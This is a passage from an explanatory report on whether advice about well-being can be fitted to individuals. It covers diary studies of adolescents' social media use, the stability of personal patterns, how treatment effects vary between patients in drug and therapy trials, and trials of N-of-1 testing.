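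Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in a published letter that the smaller figure is a kind of standard error and does not measure individual differences. Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia's *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN* is subtitled "Within-sample temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". That phrase fairly describes how a group average moves over time, but this movement has little to do with how alike the group's members are.

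Fisher and colleagues also report that average ratings were statistically the same for individuals and groups on 14 of the 15 measures. This doesn't show that averages describe individuals well, because in a complete spreadsheet the average of the row averages always equals the average of the column averages, however different the rows are.

The variation in correlations is much better evidence. The correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure had a standard deviation of 0.23 across people. Some of that variation must be due to chance, because each person's correlation is an estimate. The standard error of a correlation is roughly (1 − r²) ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the number of answers. For a correlation of 0.47 and 130 answers, that is about 0.07. Subtracting the variance due to chance gives 0.23² − 0.07² = 0.048, so the real differences between people have a standard deviation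 of about 0.22.

This calculation treats the 130 answers as independent, but moods measured close together seldom are. Fisher and colleagues therefore removed the part of each answer that earlier answers could predict and recalculated the correlations. The standard deviation fell only from 0.23 to 0.22. Chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 0.23 only if the 130 answers contained as little information as about 12 independent ones. That is hard to believe, so people's patterns do differ.

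How much this matters depends on the pattern. If each person's true correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure is drawn from a bell curve, about 95% of people's correlations fall between 0.04 and 0.90. An assistant relying on the group result would misjudge how closely the two are linked in a particular user, but would almost never be wrong that they tend to rise and fall together.

For fear and avoidance, the same reasoning suggests that about one person in seven has a negative correlation. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that every correlation across people was positive, and suggests that the exceptions may be more likely to approach a situation when they feel afraid. They could equally be people for whom avoidance works, who feel less afraid on afternoons when they stay home. A therapist would advise these two groups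 quite differently, but the correlation doesn't distinguish them.

An average correlation near zero can hide the most variation between people. In a study of people with personality disorders who filled in a daily diary for 100 days, positive and negative mood had a correlation of 0.01 across people and 0.05 within the average person. From either figure, the two moods would seem unrelated. But individual correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2 after allowing for chance, so about a third of these people would have a correlation above 0.25 or below −0.15. As in case B of the walking example, the average would be accurate but would describe rather few of them.

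### Who feels better after scrolling?

Most research on whether such differences matter for advice has concerned teenagers and social media. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds six times a day for a week how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour, and received 2,155 completed questionnaires. On average, the teenagers were neither happier nor less happy after using social media. But Beyens and colleagues report that 46% felt better after passive use (looking at other people's posts and messages without responding), while 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse.

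These influential percentages depend heavily on the cut-off the researchers chose, so an assistant could mislead a user by repeating them as if they described three kinds of teenager. Beyens and colleagues counted a teenager as feeling better or worse if the correlation between passive use and happiness was at least 0.10 in either direction. They also reported how many teenagers had stronger correlations, so readers can see how other cut-offs would change the percentages.

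| Smallest correlation that counts | Better | No different | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| 0.30 | 15% | 85% | 0% |

Chance also matters, because each teenager completed only about 34 questionnaires. Suppose all 63 had the same weak link between passive use and happiness, equal to the group's average, and a researcher estimated it separately for each of them. Judging from the variation that Beyens and colleagues report, estimation error alone would place about 41% of the teenagers in the "better" group, 42% in the middle and 17% in the "worse" group, which is not far from the published split.

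Beyens and colleagues had stronger evidence than the split, however. They tested whether a statistical model fitted the data better if it let the link differ between teenagers. It did in two of six analyses, both times by too much to attribute to chance. One analysis looked at whether teenagers had used any social media passively, but the link did not differ significantly between teenagers when the researchers looked at minutes spent on social media instead. The other looked at minutes spent viewing Instagram, where 74% of teenagers showed little or no link, 17% a positive one and 9% a negative one. Some real differences therefore seem likely, but a teenager could be in one group for Instagram and another for social media as a whole.

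The newest large study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), found a very different split. In early 2023, 479 Dutch teenagers filled in a diary every evening for 100 days. More time on social media went with lower well-being for 64% of them, higher well-being for 11%, and neither for 24%. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that social media contributes to mental health problems in most adolescents.

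Van der Wal and colleagues classed a standardised effect as negative if it was below −0.05 and positive if it was above 0.05, so "negative" covers some very small differences. The average effect was −0.08. Judging from the reported variation in use and happiness, this means that on a day with about an hour and a half more social media than usual, the average teenager rated their happiness roughly one point lower on a scale from 0 to 100. If all 479 teenagers had an effect of exactly −0.08 and a researcher estimated each one separately from 92 diary entries, about 61% would come out as negative, 28% as neither and 11% as positive. The study's percentages alone therefore can't show that the teenagers differed. This calculation doesn't prove that they were all alike, though, because the study used a model that pools information across people, which removes some of the noise.

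Van der Wal and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from the earlier study's. Their participants looked back over the whole day, so a quarrel at lunch may have affected how they remembered the rest of it, while the earlier participants reported on the past hour. Harm may also take some hours to appear, and the two studies covered different apps. On average, time on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was associated with lower well-being, WhatsApp with no difference, and Snapchat with slightly higher well-being. Fewer than 5% of TikTok users showed a positive link, compared with 41% of Snapchat users. Teenagers with mostly harmful patterns did not differ significantly from those with mostly beneficial patterns in age or in having a clear sense of who they were. More of those with mostly harmful patterns were girls, but no comparison between particular groups was significant.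 When the woman who works from home asks about social media, the assistant may therefore learn more by asking which apps she uses than by asking about her age or personality.

### Why a personal pattern is not yet a personal effect

All of these studies use the word "effect" for associations. Circumstances can produce these associations, as with the party that may make people both more talkative and happier. They can also make people's patterns differ even when an activity affects everyone in the same way. Suppose social media has no influence on the moods of two teenagers. One scrolls on the sofa after school and is cheerful because school is over, while the other scrolls at the bus stop and is unhappy because she is cold and alone. An app would record a positive association between social media and mood for the first and a negative one for the second.

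Comparing a person with herself at different times removes some misleading influences. For *Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions*, Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues (2024) questioned 154 Canadian adolescents four times a day for two weeks. Those who browsed more than others tended to report stronger negative emotions, with a correlation of 0.42. Within a person, the correlation was only 0.08. One possible reason for the gap is that girls both browsed more and reported stronger negative emotions, which could raise the correlation across people but not the one within a person. In van der Wal and colleagues' diaries, however, the two correlations were similar. Social media use and well-being had a correlation of −0.08 across people and −0.06 within them.

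Mood can also influence how people use their phones. In *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral*, Marciano, Driver and colleagues (2022) logged the phone use of 82 adolescents for up to 45 days instead of relying on memory. Well-being had almost no correlation with how long or how often they used their phones that same day. But adolescents tended to spend longer on their phones after a day of higher well-being. An assistant that saw only that a user's good moods and long phone sessions occurred together might conclude that the phone use had improved the user's mood, even if the good mood had come first.

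Several researchers have tried to find out whether social media use comes before a change in mood by checking whether use at one survey prompt predicts mood at the next. Colasante and colleagues describe the results as mixed. A study of Facebook found that people felt worse after using it, while two studies with Dutch teenagers found no clear link. Even if use consistently came before low mood, it might not be the cause, because waiting alone at a bus stop could lead first to scrolling and then to a low mood. Researchers need experiments to find out how much causal effects differ between people.

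### Six months later

A user's own pattern is useful for advice only if it persists after it has been found. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, tested whether such patterns last in 297 adolescents at one Dutch secondary school. The adolescents answered six short questionnaires a day for three weeks in late 2019 and again for three weeks in June 2020. For each period, the researchers estimated how each adolescent's happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends changed with time spent on Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp. They then checked whether the adolescents with the most positive links in the first period also had the most positive links in the second.

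These links mostly did not last. The table compares their stability with that of the adolescents' usual levels. Each figure is a correlation between the two periods.

| | Usual level | Link with social media |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Self-esteem | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Closeness to friends | 0.72 | 0.05 |

Cheerful adolescents stayed cheerful, but whether social media went with a better mood for a particular adolescent in November barely predicted whether it did in June. Only the figure for self-esteem, 0.25, differed significantly from zero.

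Pouwels and colleagues also divided the adolescents into positive, negative and neutral groups. For happiness, 49% were in the same group both times. The researchers suggest that stable characteristics may account for about half of the variance in the effects. That seems too high, because many adolescents would stay in the same group by chance. If the effects follow bell curves with the reported averages and standard deviations, and effects in the two periods are unrelated, about 39% would stay in the same group, including about 6% who would be positive twice and 3% who would be negative twice. The researchers found the same percentages for positive twice and negative twice. The evidence of lasting harm is slightly stronger for self-esteem, where 9% were negative twice, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

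Such low stability has two main explanations, which have different implications for an assistant. One is that the patterns were stable but three weeks of questionnaires measured them badly. Adolescents completed an average of 97 questionnaires in the first period and 73 in the second. With that many answers, a separate estimate of one adolescent's standardised effect would have a standard error of 0.10 to 0.12, about as large as the real differences between adolescents are likely to be. If noise made up half of the variance in the estimates in each period, it would halve the correlation between the two periods, so the true correlations would be 0.22 for happiness, 0.50 for self-esteem and 0.10 for closeness.

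Noise is therefore an important part of the explanation but probably not all of it. If the link with happiness were as stable as happiness itself, only about 15% of the variance in the estimates could be real. For closeness, the figure would be about 7%. Pouwels and colleagues also found that the link with closeness was less stable among adolescents whose estimates were less certain, but the links with happiness and self-esteem were not. The researchers warn that their stability figures may also be too low because they changed how they asked about social media use between the two periods.

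The other explanation is that the patterns really changed. Dutch schools closed between the two periods because of COVID-19, and adolescents' time with other people fell from about eight hours per weekday to two. During the first period, social media use had almost no link, on average, with feeling close to friends. By June the average link was positive, with a standardised effect of 0.09, and it was more positive among adolescents who said the pandemic had harmed their lives. Messages plausibly mattered more after months apart from friends. But a rise in the average doesn't by itself explain why adolescents' ranking relative to one another changed, since everyone's link could have risen by the same amount.

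Another finding may reflect real change, but errors could also produce it. Adolescents whose link between phone use and happiness became more positive also tended to show more positive links with self-esteem and closeness, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.38. People usually feel happier when they are also more satisfied with themselves, so a chance run of good moments during heavy phone use would make both links look more positive.

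If the trouble is noise, more measurement would help. If circumstances are changing the patterns, an assistant would need to repeat the measurements whenever a user's life changed. A pandemic is an extreme case, but a new job or the end of a relationship could also change how an evening online affects someone. Researchers could learn which explanation matters more by comparing the early and late parts of a long diary from a calmer period. Van der Wal and colleagues' 100 days of public data would suit this well. They checked only whether average levels drifted during the study, and found little drift. But average happiness can stay steady while its link with social media changes, as Pouwels and colleagues' results show.

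### Using a pattern that may not last

Suppose a 14-year-old in Pouwels and colleagues' study had shown an effect of −0.15 on happiness in the first period, among the most negative in the school. With a stability of 0.11, the best forecast for June would be about +0.01, almost the same as for anyone else. A parent who limited the child's phone use for the next year because of that diary would be relying on a pattern that had probably disappeared or never existed.

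The forecast then has to rely on the average again, but the average may not last either. The two Dutch diary studies had conflicting results on whether most teenagers feel better or worse, and the average link with closeness changed within six months. An assistant that quotes a 2019 average to a user in 2026 also assumes that the apps still work the same way, although TikTok and short videos have since changed what many people see on their phones.

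The same problem would affect the woman's trial of daily walks, which gave a combined estimate of 0.47 points when the average for other people was 0.2. That estimate is for the weeks of the trial. If the effects of walking lasted no better than the adolescents' links between social media use and happiness, even after allowing for noise, her expected gain six months later would be about 0.26 points. If they lasted as well as the links with self-esteem, it would be about 0.34. Nobody knows whether the effects of walking on a 34-year-old are as changeable as these associations among teenagers. They may well be steadier, since a walk changes less from year to year than a social media feed does.

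An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can rely more on some personal facts than others. A user's usual level of happiness seems to stay stable for at least half a year, so a record of it could help the assistant notice when she has been unusually low for several weeks. A note that social media makes her feel worse is less reliable, so the assistant should store it with the date and the apps she was using, and ask her again before basing advice on it.

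## How much do the effects of treatments differ between people?

Diaries can show that people's patterns differ, but only experiments can show whether an activity affects people differently. The more its effects vary, the more the woman who works from home could gain from testing her own response to walking. Most attempts to measure this variation come from medicine, especially trials of psychiatric drugs.

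### Why uneven results do not show uneven effects

In *Individual response to treatment* (2004), the statistician Stephen Senn imagines 1,000 men with erectile dysfunction who each try a new treatment once. It works for 700 of them. This result would look the same whether the treatment always works for 70% of men and never for the rest, or works for every man 70% of the time. Many readers would conclude the first. A man for whom it failed should try again only if the second is right.

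Researchers also mistake differences in how people fare for differences in what a treatment does to them. *Effects of Transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation, Neurofeedback, and their Combination* gives a recent example. Among people who received neurofeedback, which trains them to alter their own brain activity, changes in anxiety ranged from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 4. The paper describes such differences as "marked heterogeneity in treatment response". But nobody in that group finished with a score below 4, so the person whose score fell by 31 points must have started at 35 or more, close to the group's highest score of 39. People that anxious often feel better a few weeks later without any treatment.

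Even specialists can mistake the spread of patients' scores for the spread of a drug's effects. *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) compares two imaginary antidepressants that both lower depression scores by an average of 2 points more than a placebo. Patients' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points in the trial of drug A and 10 in the trial of drug B. From these figures, the paper calculates that about 7% of patients on drug A and 27% on drug B benefit by at least 8 points over placebo. But the scores could vary this much even if both drugs helped every patient by exactly 2 points, in which case nobody would benefit by 8.

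Dividing patients into "responders" and "non-responders" can also mislabel people whom a treatment helps. Senn considers an asthma drug that improves every patient's breathing by 250 ml compared with an older drug, where doctors regard 200 ml as a worthwhile difference. If a single measurement varies by chance with a standard deviation of 100 ml, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of about 141 ml. About 36% of patients measured once on each drug would then show a difference of less than 200 ml and be labelled non-responders, although the new drug improves breathing by 250 ml for all of them.

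In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration published a chart of the percentage of patients for whom various drugs do not work, including 40% for asthma. Senn (2014), in *Responder despondency*, traced the figures to a 2001 paper that took them from a drug reference book without explaining its method. He thinks the figures probably don't account for the variation within each patient.

### Four sources of variation

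Senn separates the variation in a trial's results into four parts. The table applies them to walking.

| Source | Meaning in a trial of walking |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Walking raises or lowers satisfaction on average |
| Patient | Some people are more satisfied than others whether they walk or not |
| Patient-by-treatment interaction | Walking consistently does more for some people than for others |
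| Within-patient | One person's satisfaction varies from week to week for other reasons |

Personalising advice requires knowing how much a treatment's effect varies between people, which is called the patient-by-treatment interaction. An ordinary trial can't isolate this. In a trial of walking, for example, each participant either walks or doesn't, and a walker who ends up happy may have been a happy person already. A crossover trial, in which everyone tries both options, removes the stable differences between people, but if each person tries each option only once, it can't distinguish a lasting response from a week that happened to be good.

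Repeating the crossover solves this problem. Suppose 32 asthma patients compare two drugs, and 24 of them do better on the new one by the required margin. If the same patients repeat the comparison, the results could follow either of these patterns or fall somewhere in between.

| | Response is a stable trait | Response is a matter of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Better both times | 24 | 18 |
| Better only once | 0 | 12 |
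| Better neither time | 8 | 2 |

In both columns, 24 patients do better in each round, so a single round could not tell the columns apart. Senn, Rolfe and Julious demonstrate the method on a real trial of this kind in *Investigating variability in patient response to treatment* (2011). Drug companies have rarely run such trials, so Senn regards claims that drugs do not work for most people as supposition.

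### What the spread of scores can reveal

Researchers have looked for a way to learn something about individual effects from the thousands of ordinary trials that already exist. The method they use compares how spread out the scores are in the two groups. Let D be the effect on one person, so that Y(1) = Y(0) + D. The usual rule for the variance of a sum gives:

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(Y(0), D)

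Researchers never observe D in a trial, but random assignment lets them estimate Var(Y(1)) from the treated group and Var(Y(0)) from the untreated one. If the treatment affects everybody equally, Var(D) and the covariance are both zero, so the two groups' scores have the same variance. If the variances differ by more than chance can explain, the effects must differ between people.

This test would distinguish the two cases of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, which have the same average effect. Without walks, their moods have a variance of 31.25. With walks, the variance is still 31.25 in case A, where everyone gains 2 points. In case B it falls to 11.25, because Ana has the lowest mood and gains most, while Dev has the highest and loses. The effects in case B have a variance of 20 and a covariance of −20 with the original moods, so the variance with walks is 31.25 + 20 + 2 × (−20) = 11.25.

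However, a treatment's effects can differ between people even when the treated and untreated groups have equal variances. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 8 in both groups. The effects could have a standard deviation of 4 if their correlation with people's untreated scores were −0.25. The covariance would be −0.25 × 8 × 4 = −8, and the formula would give a treated variance of 64 + 16 − 16 = 64, the same as the untreated variance. The treatment would raise low scores more than high ones on average, which would narrow the spread, but the remaining differences in its effects would widen it by the same amount.

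Without any assumption about the correlation, the standard deviation of the effects (D) can be anything from the difference between the two groups' standard deviations to their sum, which here is 0 to 16. It would be 16 if the treatment reversed everyone's position, so that a person who would have scored 10 points above the untreated average scored 10 points below the treated average. When the groups are equally spread out, the standard deviation of the effects is −2 times the standard deviation of the scores times the correlation between people's effects and their untreated scores. The table assumes an average benefit of 2 points and effects that follow a bell curve.

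| Correlation between effect and untreated score | Standard deviation of effects | People made worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 1.6 | 11% |
| −0.25 | 4 | 31% |
| −0.5 | 8 | 40% |
| −1 | 16 | 45% |

A trial in which outcomes are equally spread in both groups is compatible with every row of the table. Some negative correlation is plausible for any scale with a maximum, since someone who would rate her life at nine out of ten without treatment can gain only one point from it.

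### Antidepressants

Two research teams applied this test to antidepressants in 2020, using the same public database of 522 trials. On average, the drugs reduce depression by about 2 points more than a placebo on the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 52. Many psychiatrists suppose the average is small because some patients benefit greatly and others hardly at all.

*Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) analysed 222 placebo-controlled trials with 61,144 patients. Munkholm and colleagues divided the standard deviation of scores in the antidepressant group by that in the placebo group. The ratio was 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for the change in scores, and it did not differ between drugs. They conclude that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient.

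Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, included 169 trials with 58,687 patients and also found a ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.02). They conclude that the data fit a nearly constant effect, and that the average is the best estimate for an individual until someone identifies a group that benefits more. They doubt that patients would notice a 2-point difference, so they also want doctors to reconsider how they prescribe the drugs. Most of the teams' data came from the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

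Another analysis of the database reached the opposite conclusion by using a different ratio, which divides each group's standard deviation by its average improvement. This ratio makes sense if a group that improves twice as much also has twice the spread. But Volkmann and colleagues found that a 10% larger improvement went with only about 1% more spread. Munkholm and colleagues add that dividing by the average requires a scale with a true zero, which depression questionnaires lack.

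Volkmann and colleagues also calculated how much the effects could vary if the true ratio were 1.02, the top of their interval. The last column assumes that effects follow a bell curve. Seven points is at the upper end of proposed thresholds for a clinically significant benefit.

| Correlation between effect and improvement on placebo | Largest standard deviation of effects | Patients who gain over 7 points |
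|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 9% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22% |
| −1 | 15.5 | 37% |

They regard the lower rows as unlikely, and there is a good argument for this. If the effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation would have to lie between about −0.36 and −0.30 to keep the ratio within their interval. With a standard deviation of 1.5, any correlation from about −0.20 to just above zero would do. Small differences in effect therefore require less of a coincidence. But the argument is much weaker if independent evidence puts the correlation close to −0.3.

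### Antipsychotics

Researchers studying antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia believe they have found such evidence. In *The Efficacy and Heterogeneity of Antipsychotic Response in Schizophrenia*, McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2021) analysed trials with 17,202 patients. Howes and Chapman report that improvement varied less among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo. Psychiatrists took this and similar results to mean that the drugs' effects were fairly constant. They were mistaken even by the test's own logic, because a narrower spread is also a sign that effects differ, as it was for Ana and Dev.

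A year later, three of the same researchers and five new colleagues reanalysed data from the same patients in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia* (McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues, 2022). They object that the earlier interpretation was based on the assumption of a zero or positive correlation between a drug's effect and a patient's improvement on placebo. They estimated this correlation in three ways, obtained −0.32, −0.39 and −0.62, and used the weakest, −0.32.

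The average benefit was 8.6 points on a scale of schizophrenia symptoms, and the new calculation put the standard deviation of the effects at 13.5 points. This would mean that a quarter of patients gain at least 17.7 points from the drugs, while another quarter do at least half a point worse than they would on placebo. With the correlation of −0.62, the standard deviation would be 23.3 points. Both analyses used the same patient scores, so the reversal came entirely from the assumed correlation.

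The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence for that correlation than it seems. McCutcheon and colleagues see no reason why any of their methods would be biased towards a negative result, but all three methods use the same placebo scores on both sides of the comparison.

- The estimate of −0.62 came from patients who took a placebo for about five weeks and then a drug. A patient's improvement on placebo was the starting score minus the score at the end of the placebo period. The drug's effect was that same end-of-placebo score minus the final score. If a patient happened to have a bad day at the end of the placebo period, the placebo would look worse and the drug would look better. Even if neither had any effect and scores merely fluctuated at random around a constant level, the correlation would be −0.5.
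- For the estimate of −0.32, the researchers predicted each patient's benefit from age, sex and initial severity. The prediction relied partly on the final scores of the 88 patients on placebo, and the same scores determined how much those patients had improved.
- The estimate of −0.39 compared whole trials. A trial's treatment effect is the drug group's average improvement minus the placebo group's, so a placebo group that does well by luck makes the drug look weak. McCutcheon and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation between trials may not hold between patients.

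The true correlation may still be negative, because patients who recover on a placebo have little left for a drug to improve. Nobody knows how strongly negative it is, and ordinary trials cannot measure it. If −0.32 applied to antidepressants too, their effects would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, about 15% of patients would gain more than 7 points, and about a third would be worse off. The antidepressant and antipsychotic researchers therefore disagree mainly about the size of this correlation.

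Repeated crossover trials could measure how much a treatment's effects differ between people, but they are hard to run for these illnesses. Munkholm and colleagues point out that antidepressants take weeks to work, that symptoms fluctuate in the meantime, and that withdrawal effects can last a long time.

### Therapy, exercise and happiness

Trials of psychotherapy provide better evidence that effects differ. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* pooled 11 trials of computer-based therapy for depression. The variance of depression scores was 18% lower in the therapy group than in the control group, with a 95% interval from 33% lower to no difference. If the estimate is right, the standard deviation of the therapy's effects must be at least 9% of the standard deviation of the control group's scores. The therapy may have helped most those people who would otherwise have remained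 very depressed, which would explain the lower variance.

*Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Trials on Psychotherapy of Depression* found the opposite pattern, with outcomes varying more after psychological treatment than in control groups. A wider spread also implies that effects differ between people, though not necessarily because they respond differently to the same sessions. A trial measures the effect of being offered therapy, and someone who attends twice will usually gain less than someone who attends every week.

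For exercise, researchers have mostly tested physical outcomes. *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations* brings together 11 meta-analyses of outcomes such as fitness, blood pressure and body mass index. In all of them, the 95% interval for the extra variance in the exercise groups included zero. *A Systematic Review Examining the Approaches Used to Estimate Interindividual Differences* describes more mixed results, including one dataset in which responses seemed to differ for body mass but not clearly for waist size. Bonafiglia, Brennan and colleagues (2019), in *An appraisal of the SDIR as an estimate of true individual differences*, warn that dropout or changes in diet and everyday activity can distort such comparisons. If people who respond badly to a programme leave it, those who remain will look more alike than the full group would have.

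*Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* found a similar pattern more broadly. In most of the published trials it reviewed, the treatment hardly changed the variability of outcomes, or even reduced it. The review adds that people may still need different advice when a treatment affects them all equally, because they differ in how much they mind its costs and side effects. For example, an hour's walk could benefit two people equally but be worthwhile only for the one with an hour to spare.

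Research on happiness provides much less evidence on this question. *The Impact of Baseline Mindfulness Scores on Mindfulness-Based Intervention Outcomes* reports that people who began a mindfulness course with lower mindfulness scores changed more, and that initial scores alone explained 28% to 76% of the variation in change. But people with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time whether they meditate or not, so this result does not show that the course affected them differently. The main reviews of gratitude exercises and similar activities report average effects. There is no established figure for how much the effects of a gratitude journal or a daily walk on life satisfaction vary between people.

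Comparing variances is unlikely to show soon how much effects on well-being differ between people. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the effects of walking have a standard deviation of 0.4 and are uncorrelated with how satisfied people would be otherwise, walking would raise the standard deviation of satisfaction only to 2.04. A trial would need about 41,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, more than twice as many as took part in the Big Joy Project. If the correlation were −0.1 instead of zero, the standard deviation would stay at 2, and a trial of any size would have no increase to detect.

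A repeated crossover trial could detect the same spread of effects with far fewer people. About 130 would be enough if each completed the eight-week walking trial described earlier, which has four pairs of weeks. A few studies of well-being already use this design. In one of them, the junior doctors' trial of breathing exercises, chance could explain the individual differences, but each doctor completed only two pairs of weeks. Repeated crossovers would miss any differences in benefits that build up slowly.

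### Differences between studies are not differences between people

Reviews often report how much average effects vary between studies, which is easy to confuse with how much effects vary between people. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) puts the average benefit of psychotherapy over usual treatment at half a standard deviation, with 95% of studies' average effects between a quarter and three-quarters. An assistant can't conclude from this range that a particular user is almost certain to gain at least a quarter of a standard deviation. If the effects on individuals within each study had a standard deviation of 0.5, about one patient in six would do worse with therapy than with usual treatment, even though nearly every study found a clear average benefit.

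Many reviews report a statistic called I², which also describes differences between studies. It estimates how much of the variation in their results is real rather than due to chance. If researchers ran twenty huge trials with people like those in case B, each would find an average gain of 2 points and I² would be close to zero, even though the effects on individuals ranged from −4 to +8.

A high I² doesn't show that patients respond differently either. *Is there an excess of significant findings in published studies of psychotherapy for depression?* reports an I² of 72% across 149 studies. Effects were larger in studies that compared therapy with a waiting list, so some of the variation came from the choice of comparison rather than from the patients. An assistant can still use differences between studies when they reflect who took part or how a programme was run, as they did when Opower's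 energy reports reached less prosperous communities.

Researchers can even mistake chance differences between the sites of a single trial for differences between patients. Senn describes a trial of the heart drug propranolol at 31 centres, where it reduced deaths from 9.8% to 7.2% overall. At 10 of the centres, more patients died on the drug than on placebo, and a later analysis concluded that it might be harming some kinds of patient. Senn and a colleague reanalysed the data and found no variation between centres beyond what chance would produce. Each centre had so few deaths that chance alone would have reversed the result at about 10 of the 31, so patients at those centres had no more reason to refuse the drug than patients elsewhere.

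## Do people do better when advice is fitted to them?

Researchers can test personalised advice without first finding out how much the effects of walking or therapy differ between people. They randomly assign people to advice or treatment that is either personalised or standard, then compare how the two groups are doing later. The result is the average effect of personalising, so it can't show whether a particular user gained, but a developer needs that average to decide whether an assistant should personalise its advice.

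A trial of fitted advice can show little benefit even if people respond very differently to the same activity, because the advice may misjudge what suits each person or people may not follow it.

### N-of-1 trials compared with usual care

Doctors who treat chronic pain often try one drug after another until something seems to work. *The PREEMPT study* (Barr, Marois and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned trial of whether patients do better when they test their treatments systematically. Each patient in the N-of-1 group works with a clinician to choose two treatments to compare, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, or paracetamol and acupuncture. A phone app puts the treatments in random order, tells the patient when to switch, and asks about pain and side effects every day. After 4 to 12 weeks, the patient and clinician review the results together and agree on a long-term plan. Patients in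 the other group continue their usual care.

*Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials* (Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 215 patients in northern California. The main outcome was how much pain interfered with daily life after six months, on a scale from 41 to 78. Interference fell in both groups, and it fell 1.36 points more in the N-of-1 group, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% interval ran from 2.91 points better to 0.19 points worse). Richard Kravitz told the medical news site Healio (2018) that this was "contrary to our expectations". The N-of-1 patients felt more involved in decisions about their medication, but they did no better on other measures, such as pain intensity and overall health. Even so, 88% of them thought the app could help people like them.

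The trial was too small to show that self-testing is useless. Starting scores in the N-of-1 group had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the estimated benefit was about 0.23 standard deviations, similar to that of many happiness exercises. If that were the true benefit, a trial of this size would have had only about a 40% chance of a significant result. Researchers would need about 570 patients for an 80% chance. But the N-of-1 patients also had a daily task and a planned discussion of their results, and either could have helped them even if comparing treatments did not.

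The benefit may have been small or absent because of what patients did with their results. In *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, Kravitz, Marois and colleagues (2021) asked 87 of them before and after the trial which of their two treatments they preferred. Of these patients, 40% changed their answer, though often not toward the treatment their own results favored. The table uses two definitions of a clear result. The strict one requires at least a 97.5% probability that one treatment relieved the patient's pain better than the other. The loose one only requires that a treatment did better, by any amount, on pain and on at least three of five other outcomes, such as sleep and fatigue.

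| Out of 87 patients | Strict definition | Loose definition |
|---|---|---|
| Had a clear result | 21 | 55 |
| Preferred the losing treatment afterwards | 6 | 11 |
| Changed their preference in line with the result | 4 | 13 |

The loose definition can easily count chance differences as clear results. Even if two treatments were identical, one would do better on pain by luck, and at least half the time it would also lead on three of the other five outcomes. So 44 or more of the 55 clear results could be chance. The strict definition is more trustworthy, because chance alone would produce only about four clear results, compared with the 21 found. But by that definition, only four patients changed their minds in line with the evidence, and all four had been unsure beforehand. Three patients had started out preferring the treatment that turned out worse, and none of them switched.

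Some of these patients may have had good reasons. Someone who has been in pain for ten years has already tried many treatments informally, and may care more about staying alert at work than about a small difference in pain. Patients also told the researchers that they had paid at least as much attention to their daily ratings as to the final graphs. Still, a test can't improve people's choices much if it seldom produces a clear result and they seldom change what they do when it does. In the stress trial described earlier, about half of the participants also chose a technique other than the one their report recommended.

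PREEMPT is one of few trials of this kind. *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) searched for every randomised comparison between N-of-1 trials and ordinary care and found 12, eight of which had published results. Only one showed a significant benefit in its main outcome, which was how acceptable parents found a drug for their children's attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. That study was not truly randomised, because it compared families who attended different clinics.

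Most of the 12 trials enrolled fewer than 70 patients, so they could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Several found advantages in secondary outcomes. In the largest, patients with an irregular heartbeat had fewer episodes after an N-of-1 trial, but nearly 30% of them dropped out. Their quality of life, the main outcome, did not improve significantly. A study of 51 people with osteoarthritis found higher costs and more reports of side effects in the N-of-1 group, perhaps because researchers asked those patients about them more carefully. None of the 12 trials tested advice about how to be happier.

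### Psychotherapy fitted to the patient

Therapists have more evidence, mostly about fitting treatment to a patient's characteristics before it starts. *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions* (Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2023) reviews 14 randomised trials that compared personalised with standardised therapy. Personalised therapy did better in eight, although in three of those the advantage appeared only in some patients, and in one it appeared on only one of three main outcomes. Five trials found no significant difference, and standardised therapy did better in one.

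Nine trials, with 5,134 patients, had enough detail to combine. Personalised therapy had an average advantage of 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.39. Without the two trials at highest risk of bias, the advantage fell to 0.14, but the interval narrowed to between 0.08 and 0.20.

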